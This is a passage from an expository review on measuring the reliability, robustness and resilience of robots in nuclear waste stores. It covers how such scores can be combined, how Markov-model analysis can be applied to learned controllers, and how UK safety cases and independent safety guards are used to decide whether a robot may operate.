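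### Retrying and replanning

The simplest way to recover is to try again. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give the example of a task that fails 5% of the time and a recovery that also fails 5% of the time, so only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of tasks end in failure. They therefore argue that assessors should not judge a robot by single attempts alone, since people also owe much of their success to correcting their mistakes.

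The calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed after a failure as at any other time. If the arm missed a sharp edge because the light was poor, it will probably miss the edge again. If half of the second attempts fail, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, ten times the figure in the example. A second attempt is more likely to succeed if the robot changes something first, such as the camera angle or the grip.

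In the LEAF tests with GPT-6 Astra, the robot's success rate rose from 50% on the first attempt to 86.7% within three attempts, close to the ideal case of independent attempts, which would give 87.5%. However, in most tasks the testers reset the scene before each retry.

### Human repair in nuclear gloveboxes

At present, a person often decides how a robot should recover from an error. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin analyse these decisions for robot arms that sort waste in gloveboxes. Some errors can happen in any robot task, such as a collision, a bad grasp or a misidentified object. Others are specific to glovebox work, such as moving too close to a radioactive item, putting waste in the wrong category or breaching the containment.

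The consequences of an error depend on where the robot is working. A clumsy grasp of a sharp object might only scratch an ordinary robot arm, but in a glovebox it could tear the arm's protective sleeve, let contamination in or even break the containment. Retrying the grasp cannot undo this damage, so the arm has to stop before it happens.

The right fix also depends on the cause. A small correction may be enough if noise in a motor has made the arm drift, but if the motor has failed, someone has to repair or replace the robot. Poor lighting, a blocked camera and an operator's mistake can all produce the same bad grasp, so a robot that reports only "grasp failed" leaves the operator to find the cause.

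A performance curve captures wrongly sorted waste poorly, because the arm continues at its normal rate after the mistake. Output falls only when someone notices and reopens the container. The recovery time should therefore start at the error rather than at its discovery. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that small undetected errors can compound into severe ones.

In one proposed design, the robot and the operator report errors to each other, because people are good at spotting mistakes. Too many false alarms from the interface would undermine this. The paper describes the design but includes no experiment, so it does not show how many errors operators catch or how long repairs take. A trial could plant known errors, such as a mislabelled item, and time both their discovery and their correction.

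### Reconfiguration after damage

Prorok and colleagues group methods for making robot teams resilient by when they are used. Designers can add spare capacity before a disruption, the team can change how it works during it, and engineers can learn from the data afterwards. In the drum store, examples might be a second lidar, a switch to wheel counts and a detector retrained on dusty pictures.

A single performance curve can show the benefit of the spare lidar or the switch, but an assessor can see learning only by comparing curves from successive disruptions. Koenig and colleagues measure such improvement as "antifragility", an increase in resilience over time. Their own example shows that the score can be misleading, because a high score does not mean that performance is acceptable. Of four classifiers that identified gases in a pipeline, the one that never learned after its initial training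 had the highest antifragility score, although its accuracy was always below the 80% threshold and got worse with time. Its score also almost doubled when the researchers changed the method for finding dips in the curve.

Prorok and colleagues consider measuring resilience an open problem. They want measures that include how long a robot team takes to settle into a new way of working, how well it then performs, and how many different arrangements it can still function in. Their survey collects methods and does not test how well a damaged team recovers, so the case for reconfiguration in hazardous places rests more on sound design arguments than on measured recoveries.

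### Recovery from attacks on a robot's devices

*RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) presents software that determines whether a robot can carry on when an attacker interferes with some of its devices. It checks whether any affected device is essential to the current task, whether the robot's estimated performance is still high enough, and whether an available countermeasure would fix any problem found by the first two checks. The software classes the robot as resilient if it needs no countermeasure or if one would work, and stops it otherwise.

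The performance estimate comes from a formula and not from the robot's actual work:

ψ = exp(−(a × essential devices affected + b × other devices affected))

In one scenario, the attack disabled both arms of a simulated two-armed robot that only had to drive to a goal. Whether the robot reached it depended on the value the engineers chose for b. With b = 0.04, the estimate stayed above 0.9, well over the minimum of 0.72, and the robot finished its task. With b = 0.20, the same attack lowered the estimate to 0.67, and the software halted the robot even though it could still drive. When the software could restore one arm, the estimate rose to about 0.81 and the robot finished.

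Imrell and colleagues tested the software in eight scenarios covering the possible combinations of answers and found that it behaved as its definitions require. For one scenario, a table lists the task as halted, but the text describes it as completed. In all eight scenarios, the software detected every attack, and every countermeasure it applied worked completely. The tests, all run in simulation, checked the decision logic but did not estimate how often a real robot would detect an attack or recover from one.

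The logic also has a weakness for hazardous sites. If an essential device is affected and no countermeasure exists, the robot halts even when its estimated performance is acceptable. In one scenario, it halted with an estimated performance of 0.86, above the minimum of 0.80. In a high-dose area, returning to the dock with reduced performance may be safer than halting.

### Help from other robots

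If a robot cannot free itself, another robot might free it. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) describes an accidental example in its review of the Subterranean Challenge. A tracked robot bumped into a stuck wheeled robot and tipped it free, but the collision made the tracked robot lose its place on the map. The number of fully working robots in the pair therefore stayed at one.

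Some robots in the contest stayed stuck. One four-legged robot slipped on a rail 40 metres from the start, and its team could not recover it. Another team tried to free stuck robots by steering other robots remotely, but abandoned most of the stuck ones because the only operator was too busy with the rest. Team CoSTAR did better with automatic recovery behaviours, which mostly worked, although its four-legged robots still had 1.1 critical failures per kilometre.

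Whether a rescue is worth attempting depends on the time left and the risk to the rescuer. Suppose two robots each inspect 10 drums an hour and one gets stuck with three hours to go. Without a rescue, the team misses 30 inspections. A successful rescue that occupies the other robot for an hour reduces that to 20, but a failed one that strands both raises it to 60. On average, attempting the rescue reduces the loss only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. With less than two hours left, even a rescue that was sure to succeed would lose more inspections than it saved, though it might still be worthwhile to clear a blocked aisle.

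Mitchell and colleagues tested a more deliberate form of teamwork in a mock-up nuclear facility in Cumbria. Two wheeled robots mapped the area, and a small drone found a puddle beside a drum. A third wheeled robot used radar to tell whether the floor was dry, wet with water or wet with a salt solution that stood in for radioactive liquid. A fixed arm then gave a four-legged robot a radiation sensor, which the robot carried to the spill and used to scan to a height of about 1.2 metres. The team simulated the radiation readings for safety, and an operator steered the four-legged robot for part of the job.

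This arrangement could limit the damage from a breakdown. If one robot carried every sensor and got stuck, the whole inspection would stop, whereas a fleet that shares the sensors among its robots might lose only some of its abilities. But no robot broke down in the demonstration, and the team did not measure a rescue or a recovery time. The facility's wireless network, which a rescue would depend on, sometimes prevented robots from starting their missions. *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a digital system that can coordinate up to 1,800 robots, sensors and other assets. A large fleet offers more potential helpers, but to measure its resilience, testers would still have to disable a robot deliberately, record the whole fleet's output and see how much of the lost output the other robots restore.

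## Combining the three properties in one criterion

A buyer who has separate results for a robot's reliability, robustness and resilience still has to decide whether the robot is good enough, or which of two robots to buy. The buyer can average the results, set a minimum for each, compare them side by side, or calculate how likely a mission is to end well, and these methods can lead the buyer to choose different robots.

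### Averages and minimums

Suppose an assessor scores two drum-store robots from 0 to 1 on each property. (All numbers for the drum store are again invented.)

| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Robustness | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Resilience | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The averages are equal, although robot C loses far more of its performance in dust. Weighting the properties can put either robot ahead, so whoever sets the weights can decide which one ranks first. If reliability counts for 50%, robustness for 20% and resilience for 30%, robot C scores 0.90 and robot D scores 0.85. If the weights for reliability and robustness are swapped, robot C scores 0.78 and robot D still scores 0.85.

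The three scores also measure different things, such as the share of rounds finished and the share of performance kept in dust. Raising robot C's reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 would prevent nine in ten of its failures in clear air, but it would raise the robot's average by only 0.003, the same as raising its robustness from 0.60 to 0.609.

If each property has a minimum score, a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. With a minimum of 0.80 for all three, robot D passes and robot C fails. If the store needs a reliability of 0.95, both fail. But minimums do not rank the robots that pass, and a robot that narrowly misses one is rejected just like a robot that falls far short. A good robot is also more likely to be rejected when it has more tests to pass. A robot with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

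An assessor can also report the three scores as a profile, without a total, as Yang and colleagues do in their list of concerns for physical AI. A profile is enough to choose between two robots if one is at least as good as the other on every property. Robot C is better on reliability and resilience but worse on robustness, so the buyer still has to weigh the properties, and may do so without writing the weights down.

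### The probability of a good outcome

The three properties depend on each other during a mission. Robustness matters only if something disturbs the robot, and recovery matters only if the disturbance disrupts its operation. Averaging the three properties ignores this dependence, but a simple model of one round in the drum store can account for it.

A disturbance, such as a dust cloud, occurs with probability d. The robot resists it with probability r. If the disturbance upsets the robot, the robot recovers and finishes the round with probability c. Some other fault, such as a burnt-out motor, ends the round with probability f. Roughly, f measures unreliability in normal conditions, r measures robustness and c measures resilience.

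A round can go well in three ways: no disturbance occurs (1 − d), the robot resists one (dr), or it is upset and recovers (d(1 − r)c). In each case, no other fault may occur. The probability of success is therefore

Success = (1 − f)[(1 − d) + d(r + (1 − r)c)]

Suppose f = 0.01, d = 0.2, r = 0.7 and c = 0.8. Of 1,000 rounds, 800 have no disturbance. The robot resists the disturbance in 140 of the remaining 200 and recovers in 48 of the other 60. Without other faults, 988 rounds would succeed. Other faults spoil 1% of these, so the probability of success is 0.978.

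The model also shows which improvement would help most. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.8 gives 0.982, while raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.984. Better resistance prevents 20 upsets per 1,000 rounds but saves only four rounds, because the robot would have recovered from the other 16 upsets anyway. Better recovery saves six of the 60 rounds in which the robot is upset.

Improving one property can make another worse. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, argue that the flexibility that makes a system resilient can reduce its reliability if it adds complexity or more interacting parts. Conversely, a system optimised for normal operation may be brittle when something unexpected happens. Their paper is conceptual and concerns infrastructure such as water and power networks, but the outcome model can quantify the trade-off. If new recovery equipment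 raises c from 0.8 to 0.9 but also raises f from 0.010 to 0.016, the gain disappears.

### How the assumptions can fail

The model assumes that the four probabilities are independent. This assumption often fails for recovery, because the dust that disrupts the robot may also make recovery harder. Suppose testers measured c = 0.8 by confusing the robot's localisation in clear air, but the robot recovers only 40% of the time in thick dust. The probability of success is then 0.954, and the robot fails about twice as often as the model predicted.

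Other faults may also depend on the disturbance. If dust gets into the motors and raises f to 0.05 in disturbed rounds, the probability of success falls to 0.971. The model also allows only one disturbance per round. The robot gets through one dust cloud 94% of the time but three in a row only 83%, even if the first two do it no lasting harm.

It also assumes that the assessor knows d. If dust clouds are twice as common as expected, the probability of success falls to 0.966.

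The definition of a disturbance has to be the same for d and r. Suppose 60 of the 200 disturbed rounds have thick dust, which always upsets the robot, and the other 140 have thin dust, which never does. An assessor who counts only thick dust as a disturbance should use d = 0.06 and r = 0, which again gives 0.978. A supplier who combines the d for thick dust with the r for all dust would get 0.986, which is too high.

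Assessors cannot estimate d for an event they have not thought of. Paglioni and colleagues point out that resilience engineers often study events too improbable for an ordinary reliability analysis to include. Leaving such events out of the model in effect sets their probability to zero.

### Counting a safe stop as acceptable

So far, a round has counted as good only if the robot finished it. A nuclear site might also accept a round in which the robot gives up and reaches a safe state. If a robot that fails to recover stops safely with probability s, then

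Acceptable = (1 − f)[1 − d(1 − r)(1 − c)(1 − s)]

With s = 0.9, the drum-store robot's score rises from 0.978 to 0.989. Better resistance or recovery would now hardly improve it, because other faults cause 10 of the 11.2 bad endings per 1,000 rounds. (This treats every other fault as a bad ending.)

The change can also reverse the ranking of two robots. The table compares the same robot with a more cautious one, which rarely tries to recover but nearly always stops safely.

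| | Original robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of recovery (c) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a safe stop otherwise (s) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Rounds finished, per 1,000 | 978.1 | 942.5 |
| Safe stops, per 1,000 | 10.7 | 47.0 |
| Bad endings, per 1,000 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

The cautious robot has slightly more acceptable rounds but leaves more than twice as many rounds unfinished. A robot that never left its dock would score even better, so a buyer who counts safe stops as acceptable also needs a requirement for finished rounds.

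Another solution is to put a price on each ending. *Decision Making under Uncertainty for Design of Resilient Engineered Systems* (2019) proposes such a framework, which models a system's redundancy, robustness and restoration to find the design with the greatest value to the firm. In the drum store, the cautious robot is the better choice only if a bad ending costs more than 51 times as much as a safe stop, with the value of the lost round included in both costs. That may well be true if a bad ending means a punctured drum, but not if it means a burnt-out motor near the dock.

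### A Markov chain of risk levels

The outcome model covers only one disturbance and one chance to recover, but a real robot may encounter disturbances and recover from them many times in a mission. A Markov chain can represent these repeated events as moves between states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others at every step.

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) built such a chain for a robot that had learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to judge several properties together as dependability, because a robot that drives in circles may be safe but is still unacceptable.

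The states in their chain are levels of risk, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. In their example, the risk is negligible beyond 3 metres and increases through a series of closer zones up to the last state, a crash. The researchers run the robot many times, record its zone at each step and count the moves between zones. If 100 of 1,000 steps that start in the closest zone lead to a safer one, the estimated probability of that move is 10%. A second, smaller chain ends the mission with a fixed probability at each step, based on the average mission length.

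Probabilistic model checking then calculates how likely the robot is to satisfy a given property, taking every possible path through the chain into account. For example, suppose that at each step in the closest zone the robot has a 10% chance of backing away, a 1% chance of crashing and an 89% chance of staying. Ignoring the end of the mission, its chance of eventually backing away is

0.1 + 0.89 × 0.1 + 0.89² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 91%

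Dong and colleagues used a program called PRISM to do such calculations for the whole chain. Their three main properties are:

- **Safety:** the probability that the mission ends without a crash.
- **Robustness:** the probability that the robot reaches the most dangerous zone and still completes the mission, divided by the probability that it reaches that zone.
- **Resilience:** 1 − (expected total deviation from a negligible-risk route in a successful mission) / (largest possible deviation).

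They also defined detection, based on how soon the robot first reaches the most dangerous zone, and recovery, based on how soon it returns from there to negligible risk. They left recovery out of the experiments because the available model checkers could not calculate it.

These definitions differ from the usual ones. Dong and colleagues define robustness as the chance of finishing after serious trouble, which is closest to c in the outcome model. Their resilience score falls with every step the robot spends near an obstacle, so a robot that never gets into trouble gets a perfect score without having recovered from anything.

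### When more noise improves the resilience score

Dong and colleagues trained their robot in a simulated maze. They also set up a physical version, a small wheeled TurtleBot3 with a lidar, in a laboratory with fixed and moving obstacles. Their results hardly changed after they had sampled about 300 runs.

Early in training, the robot had a high safety score but rarely reached its goal. This is possible because a mission counted as complete if it ended without a crash, and missions also ended when the robot had been stuck for more than 1,000 steps. In the drum store, a robot that blocked the aisle could therefore count as safe. Further training made the resilience and detection scores steadier but no better, which the researchers attribute to a training objective that did not include either score.

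They then added increasing amounts of noise to the sensor readings. Safety and robustness fell, roughly in line with the share of successful missions, but the resilience score rose. One reason they give is that the score leaves out missions that end in a crash.

Suppose, for example, that ten missions succeed, nine with a deviation of 0.2 and one with 0.8. The average deviation is 0.26, so resilience is 0.74. If more noise makes the worst mission end in a crash, that mission drops out of the calculation and resilience rises to 0.80. An average of safety and resilience would let this spurious gain offset part of the loss in safety.

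The published formula does not quite match this explanation. Taken literally, it assigns an infinite deviation to any run that never completes, so the expected deviation would be infinite whenever a crash is possible. The reported scores were presumably calculated from successful missions only.

The chain also simplifies the robot's behaviour by making the probability of the next move depend only on the current zone, although a robot heading towards a wall is in more danger than one driving away from it. Distance is a poor measure of risk in a drum store, because a robot in a narrow aisle is always close to something. The researchers expect users to define risk differently for each application. If none of 300 sampled runs contains a crash, the chain gives a crash probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 1% per run at 95% confidence.

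An assessor can use the method to evaluate several properties from one model and see how each changes with noise, but the method does not combine them into a single score. Dong and colleagues suggest that conflicts between the properties may require trade-offs in training.

### Later work with similar models

Some of the same researchers went on to calculate a single figure for a small underwater robot that docks in a cage (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*). For each of 500 starting positions, they calculated every place the robot could reach if its sensor readings were off by up to a given amount. They counted a starting position as safe only if none of these places touched the cage, then weighted the results by the operational profile of starting positions to get the figure.

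This figure covers reliability and robustness to sensor errors, but not resilience. The researchers intended it to be more pessimistic than ordinary random sampling, and it was, because a possible collision counts against the robot even if it is unlikely. They also made the calculation about 19 times faster, at 6.7 seconds per sample on average. But the calculation requires a complete model of the robot's surroundings, which would be hard to get for a flooded reactor building, and they say it still does not scale well.

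Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* that a small error in an input to a Markov model can cause a larger error in its result. Their method therefore uses a range for each uncertain rate and calculates a range for the probability of mission success. They applied it to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore wind turbines.

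For events that happen regularly, they combine a prior estimate λ₀, which counts as much as t₀ rounds of observation, with n events in t observed rounds:

λ = (n + t₀λ₀) / (t + t₀)

Suppose one expert expects 0.1 dust clouds per round in the drum store and another expects 0.4, and each estimate is given the same weight as 20 rounds of observation. If 20 clouds then occur in 100 rounds, the estimates move to 0.18 and 0.23. For events that have never occurred, such as the loss of the robot, the method requires only rough statements of belief, as do the cautious Bayesian tests of reliability.

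Researchers still use model checking for learned systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, reports a shift from checking finished controllers to generating controllers that satisfy a specification, often with explicit trade-offs between competing objectives. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the model checker Storm to assess policies written by language models, and compares their results with the best any policy could achieve. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns Markov models for run-time monitors, and finds them more accurate and cautious than the alternatives it tested.

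### Four dimensions of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues use reliability as the covering term for AI agents that work with software. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve measures:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
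- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall score. Recovery is not a separate dimension, though retrying after a tool error counts towards robustness. They treat safety as a hard constraint outside the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

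But their safety score is itself an average:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The criterion assigns the most serious violations a severity of 1 and minor ones 0.25. A robot that punctured a drum in 1% of rounds would score 0.99, the same as a robot that scuffed the floor in 4% of rounds. A waste store would therefore need a separate limit on serious violations.

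The overall score is also designed to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. For a task with success rate p, consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)². This gives 0.64 for a success rate of 90% and 0 for 50%, but 1 for an agent that always fails. The score therefore doesn't measure the probability that a robot performs its function, and a buyer would also need a success rate.

The researchers tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, although accuracy rose considerably. Recent models estimated their own confidence better and broke fewer rules, but their consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A developer could not tell from the average alone which of these problems to work on.

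None of the agents controlled a robot, so the results do not show how consistent robots are. The measures would transfer fairly easily, though: a tester could send the drum-store robot on the same round five times and check whether it flags the same drums each time.

### Readiness of robotic foundation models

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, combine far more properties. They score robotic foundation models, which are broadly trained models that engineers can adapt to many tasks and robots, including vision-language-action models. They derived 149 yes-or-no criteria from industrial literature, in 11 groups, one of which covers robustness and reliability. A model's total score is the share of criteria it meets.

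Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 was the best of the 324 assessed models that can control a robot arm or hand, with a score of 0.12. The table compares it with two others.

| Model | Total | Adaptability | Safety | Robustness and reliability | Precision | Real-time performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SC-VLA | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
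| PaLM-E | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model with the highest total met only one of the criteria for robustness and reliability. PaLM-E met the most, but has a lower total. The scores imply that this group has 14 criteria, so a model that met all 14 and no others would have a total of 0.09. Across all 324 models, 17% met at least one of the 14.

These low scores partly reflect what the developers published. A language model, GPT-5.1, read each paper and marked a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it. A robot that recovers well from sensor faults gets no credit for that if its developers did not report it. The assessment is therefore better evidence of gaps in the published research than of how the robots would perform on site.

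Kube and colleagues compared the language model's judgments with an expert's on three papers. The two agreed on 96.6% of 447 decisions, but answering "no" every time would have given 93% agreement, because the expert marked only 31 criteria as met. The language model missed 23% of those 31. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, both totals were 18 criteria, but the counts differed in four of the 11 groups and the differences cancelled out.

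### When one number is worth having

A single number is useful in procurement because the buyer eventually has to choose one robot. Suppliers know in advance how they will be compared, and the buyer can less easily change priorities after seeing the results. Engineers can also use the number to decide what to improve next, as with r and c in the outcome model. Paglioni and colleagues add that separate assessments can miss how a system behaves as a whole, since reliability studies tend to end at the failure, where resilience studies tend to begin.

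But a supplier can raise a total by improving whatever is cheapest to improve. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. The outcome model is less open to this than an average because its weights come from how often events occur rather than from someone's preferences. A supplier can still influence the result by choosing what counts as a disturbance or a good ending.

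A single number can also look more precise than it is. Suppose tests of the drum-store robot show only that d is between 0.1 and 0.3, r between 0.6 and 0.8, c between 0.65 and 0.9, and f between 0.005 and 0.02. The probability of success could then be anywhere from 0.939 to 0.993. With such evidence, a buyer has almost no basis for preferring a robot with 0.984 to one with 0.982.

The probability of a good outcome is therefore the best of the four criteria for comparing robots, provided that the buyer first sets a limit on how often harmful endings may occur. For the drum store, the buyer could reject any robot that might puncture a drum more often than the limit allows, then rank the rest by the share of rounds they finish. The supplier should report both figures as ranges, together with the values of d, r, c and f used to calculate them.

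## Using the evidence to decide whether a robot may operate

After a buyer has chosen a robot, the operator of the waste store still has to show that the robot is safe enough for this task in this place before it may run.

UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking every measure that is reasonable for the risk it removes, usually by following recognised good practice. No reliability figure automatically qualifies a robot to operate, because the acceptable figure depends on the consequences of failure and the alternatives. One alternative is to leave the job undone, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear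 Back-End* (2025) notes that doing without robots can significantly delay work that would reduce a site's risk.

### From measurements to a permission

The operator presents its reasons in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is something the operator has to show. The evidence includes test records, proofs and design documents, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

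In the drum store, one claim might be that the robot finds at least 80 of every 100 rusty drums. This matters because a missed leak could spread contamination. The dust trials do not support the claim at a visibility of 10 metres, where the true rate could be as low as 76%. At 20 metres the detector found 88 of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of 80% to 93%. The operator can therefore make the claim only for visibilities of 20 metres or more, and needs a dust meter that keeps the robot at its dock when visibility is below 20 metres.

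The visibility is now a stated limit of use. Other limits would restrict the permission to this store, this route and this version of the software. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, warns that retraining changes a learned component unpredictably. New errors may have no apparent connection to the data that the developers changed. ONR wants operators to have a method for deciding which tests to repeat after a change, but does not expect them to repeat every test each time.

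### A hypothetical robot in a storage pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent-fuel pond more than 10 metres deep. Sellafield Ltd and ONR commented on the safety case.

The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. To support it, the operator must justify using a robot at all, identify the hazards, derive safety requirements from them and show that the design meets those requirements. The hazards include splashes from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion at the surface and a total breakdown after which the robot cannot be retrieved. Anderson and Dennis analyse only one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They estimate the resulting dose at below 2 millisieverts, a tenth of the annual limit for a UK nuclear worker. A real operator would use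 experience from its own site.

They propose two ways to deal with collisions. The first uses no AI. Whiskers surround the robot, and when one touches an obstacle, it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. The device cannot steer the robot round the obstacle, but it is simple enough for engineers to predict its behaviour and estimate how often it will fail.

The second method lets the robot take evasive action when either a learned image classifier or a separate sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, detects an obstacle. Hand-written rules determine how the robot moves. If the robot does not react in time, a timer can trigger the complete stop used in the first method.

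| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The whiskers cut the power on contact | Design: a few simple parts |
| The separate sensor detects obstacles | Conventional development and testing to a safety standard |
| The rules choose avoidance after a warning | Proof: a program checks every state the rules can reach |
| The avoidance happens in time | Design: a timer and run-time monitors |
| The image classifier detects obstacles | None, because the case makes no safety claim for it |

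Anderson and Dennis rely on a timer for the fourth claim because they knew of no tool that could check actual program code against time limits. The classifier can still raise false alarms, but if it misses an obstacle, the other sensor should detect it.

Testing also supports the case as a whole. UK practice requires both a well-controlled development process for safety software and independent checks of the finished software on its final hardware. These checks can include statistical tests like those for reliability.

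Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers now. They expect the second method to become feasible in the medium term, since the tools for checking the rules were still academic software. Neither method would help with the breakdown hazard. A robot that has lost all power in the middle of the pond needs a rope or a second robot. The case for sending the first robot in depends on its measured reliability.

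### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety system for a real robot, the four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. The main control system uses lidar to estimate the robot's position, plans a route and sends speed commands to the wheels. The safety system is a small program with a single requirement, that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

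A third program normally forwards the planner's speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop signal from the safety system it sends a speed of zero instead. The safety system can therefore stop the robot whatever the cause of the planner's error, and it would work the same way if the planner were a neural network.

The researchers verified the design in two steps. First, a model checker examined every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. Second, the proof tool Dafny confirmed that a model of the intermediary program sends only zero-speed commands after a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

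Both proofs cover less than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker cannot handle one. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so stopping slightly late can cause a collision. The first proof also concerns the program's beliefs, so it does not cover a lidar that misses the obstacle or a motor that keeps turning.

The second proof applies to a model, not to the Python code that runs on the robot. In the paper's description, normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive, but in the model a stop lasts until another message cancels it. The proof is valid for the model whichever way the robot behaves, so engineers would need to test the robot or review its code to find out what it does.

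In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It often came too close to walls and objects, and the safety system still had to intervene several times after the researchers adjusted the planner. The researchers then ran the robot in a laboratory among cones and barrels. They moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions and put others in its way as it drove, and it stopped every time. The paper does not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Benjumea and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

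Proof, testing and monitoring thus serve different purposes. A proof can cover every case of a simple decision rule, which no number of trials could do. Tests are needed for the sensors, motors and wiring that the model used in the proof leaves out. In the space-debris study by Farrell and colleagues, for example, only a physical rig revealed that some requirements conflicted with the hardware. Monitoring deals with conditions that arise only in use, and it needs a fallback, such as the simpler controller or smaller working area that Zheng and colleagues suggest for AI-controlled robots.

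### How a guard shifts the burden of proof

Suppose the limit for the drum store is one collision in 5,000 rounds. If the operator relies on the navigation software alone, showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets this limit takes about 15,000 rounds without a collision.

Now suppose the robot has a separate bumper that cuts the motors. If the software brings the robot dangerously close to a drum at most once in 50 rounds, and the bumper fails at most once in 100 uses, the robot will collide with a drum at most once in 5,000 rounds. Demonstrating the first figure takes 149 rounds without a dangerous approach, and demonstrating the second takes 299 bumper tests without a failure. The second figure is stricter, but the bumper is a simple device that a technician could easily test on a bench. Together, the two results give at least 90% confidence that both figures hold.

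The navigation software still has to be fairly good. Anderson and Dennis warn that a guard wears out if it has to act too often, and that operators may start to ignore it or switch it off.

The calculation also assumes that the guard works as well during dangerous approaches as on the bench. The Safe-ROS prototype does not guarantee this, because both of its systems use the same lidar and the same computer. If a quarter of the dangerous approaches happened in dust that blinded a shared lidar, the guard would fail in about 26% of all dangerous approaches, and there would be a collision every 194 rounds. Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to have separate computers and sensors. A mechanical bumper would avoid this problem because it works in dust.

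Even an independent guard covers only part of what the store needs:

- **Lost missions.** A robot that stops at every shadow hits no drums but photographs few of them.
- **Hazards without a sensor.** A bumper cannot tell that the wheels are carrying contamination into a clean corridor, or that the detector has classed a leaking drum as sound.
- **Places where stopping is unsafe.** A stationary robot may block the only aisle or sit beside a strong radiation source.

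Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the last problem and suggest that the safety system could lead the robot back to a door along stored waypoints. They concede that a hardware cut-off could do what their present system does, but it could not lead the robot back. However, a safety system that drives the robot would need its own reliable position estimate, which would bring back some of the localisation problems that a simple stop avoids.

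### What regulators and expert bodies ask for

The Nuclear Energy Agency's expert group drew on ten case studies from seven countries. One of its main recommendations is defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection. An operator then needs to make only a modest claim for the robot, and so has to produce less evidence.

For example, in 2017 a robot arm in the UK cut contaminated metal with a laser, using 3D computer vision to plan its movements. It worked inside a concrete cell that was much stronger than the arm and could withstand the laser, so a planning error could have ruined a cut but was very unlikely to release anything from the cell. Such a system can also show the operator a virtual robot making the cut before the real one moves.

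The agency also advises developers to talk to the regulator before settling the design, and to begin with mock-ups and a limited trial in a radioactive area. It found that permission usually has to be specific to an application, because the same robot can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. It suggests that regulators could approve a robot for a defined range of conditions, as they do for some smart instruments. A new site would then only have to show that its conditions fall within that range.

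ONR's report covers two uses of AI: finding flaws in X-ray images of welds and characterising nuclear waste. Much of its advice would also apply to a mobile robot, although neither case involves one and the report is not a formal regulatory position. Operators should compare the AI with other options over the whole life of the system. They can start with strict controls and relax them as evidence builds up, provided the system fails safely in the meantime.

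In the waste-sorting example, a learned component currently detects about 80% of the items it should. A gamma detector without AI then checks the radioactivity of the items the component has picked out. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the operators want to keep it that way. The gamma check can catch items that the component picks out wrongly, but items that the component overlooks need another safeguard.

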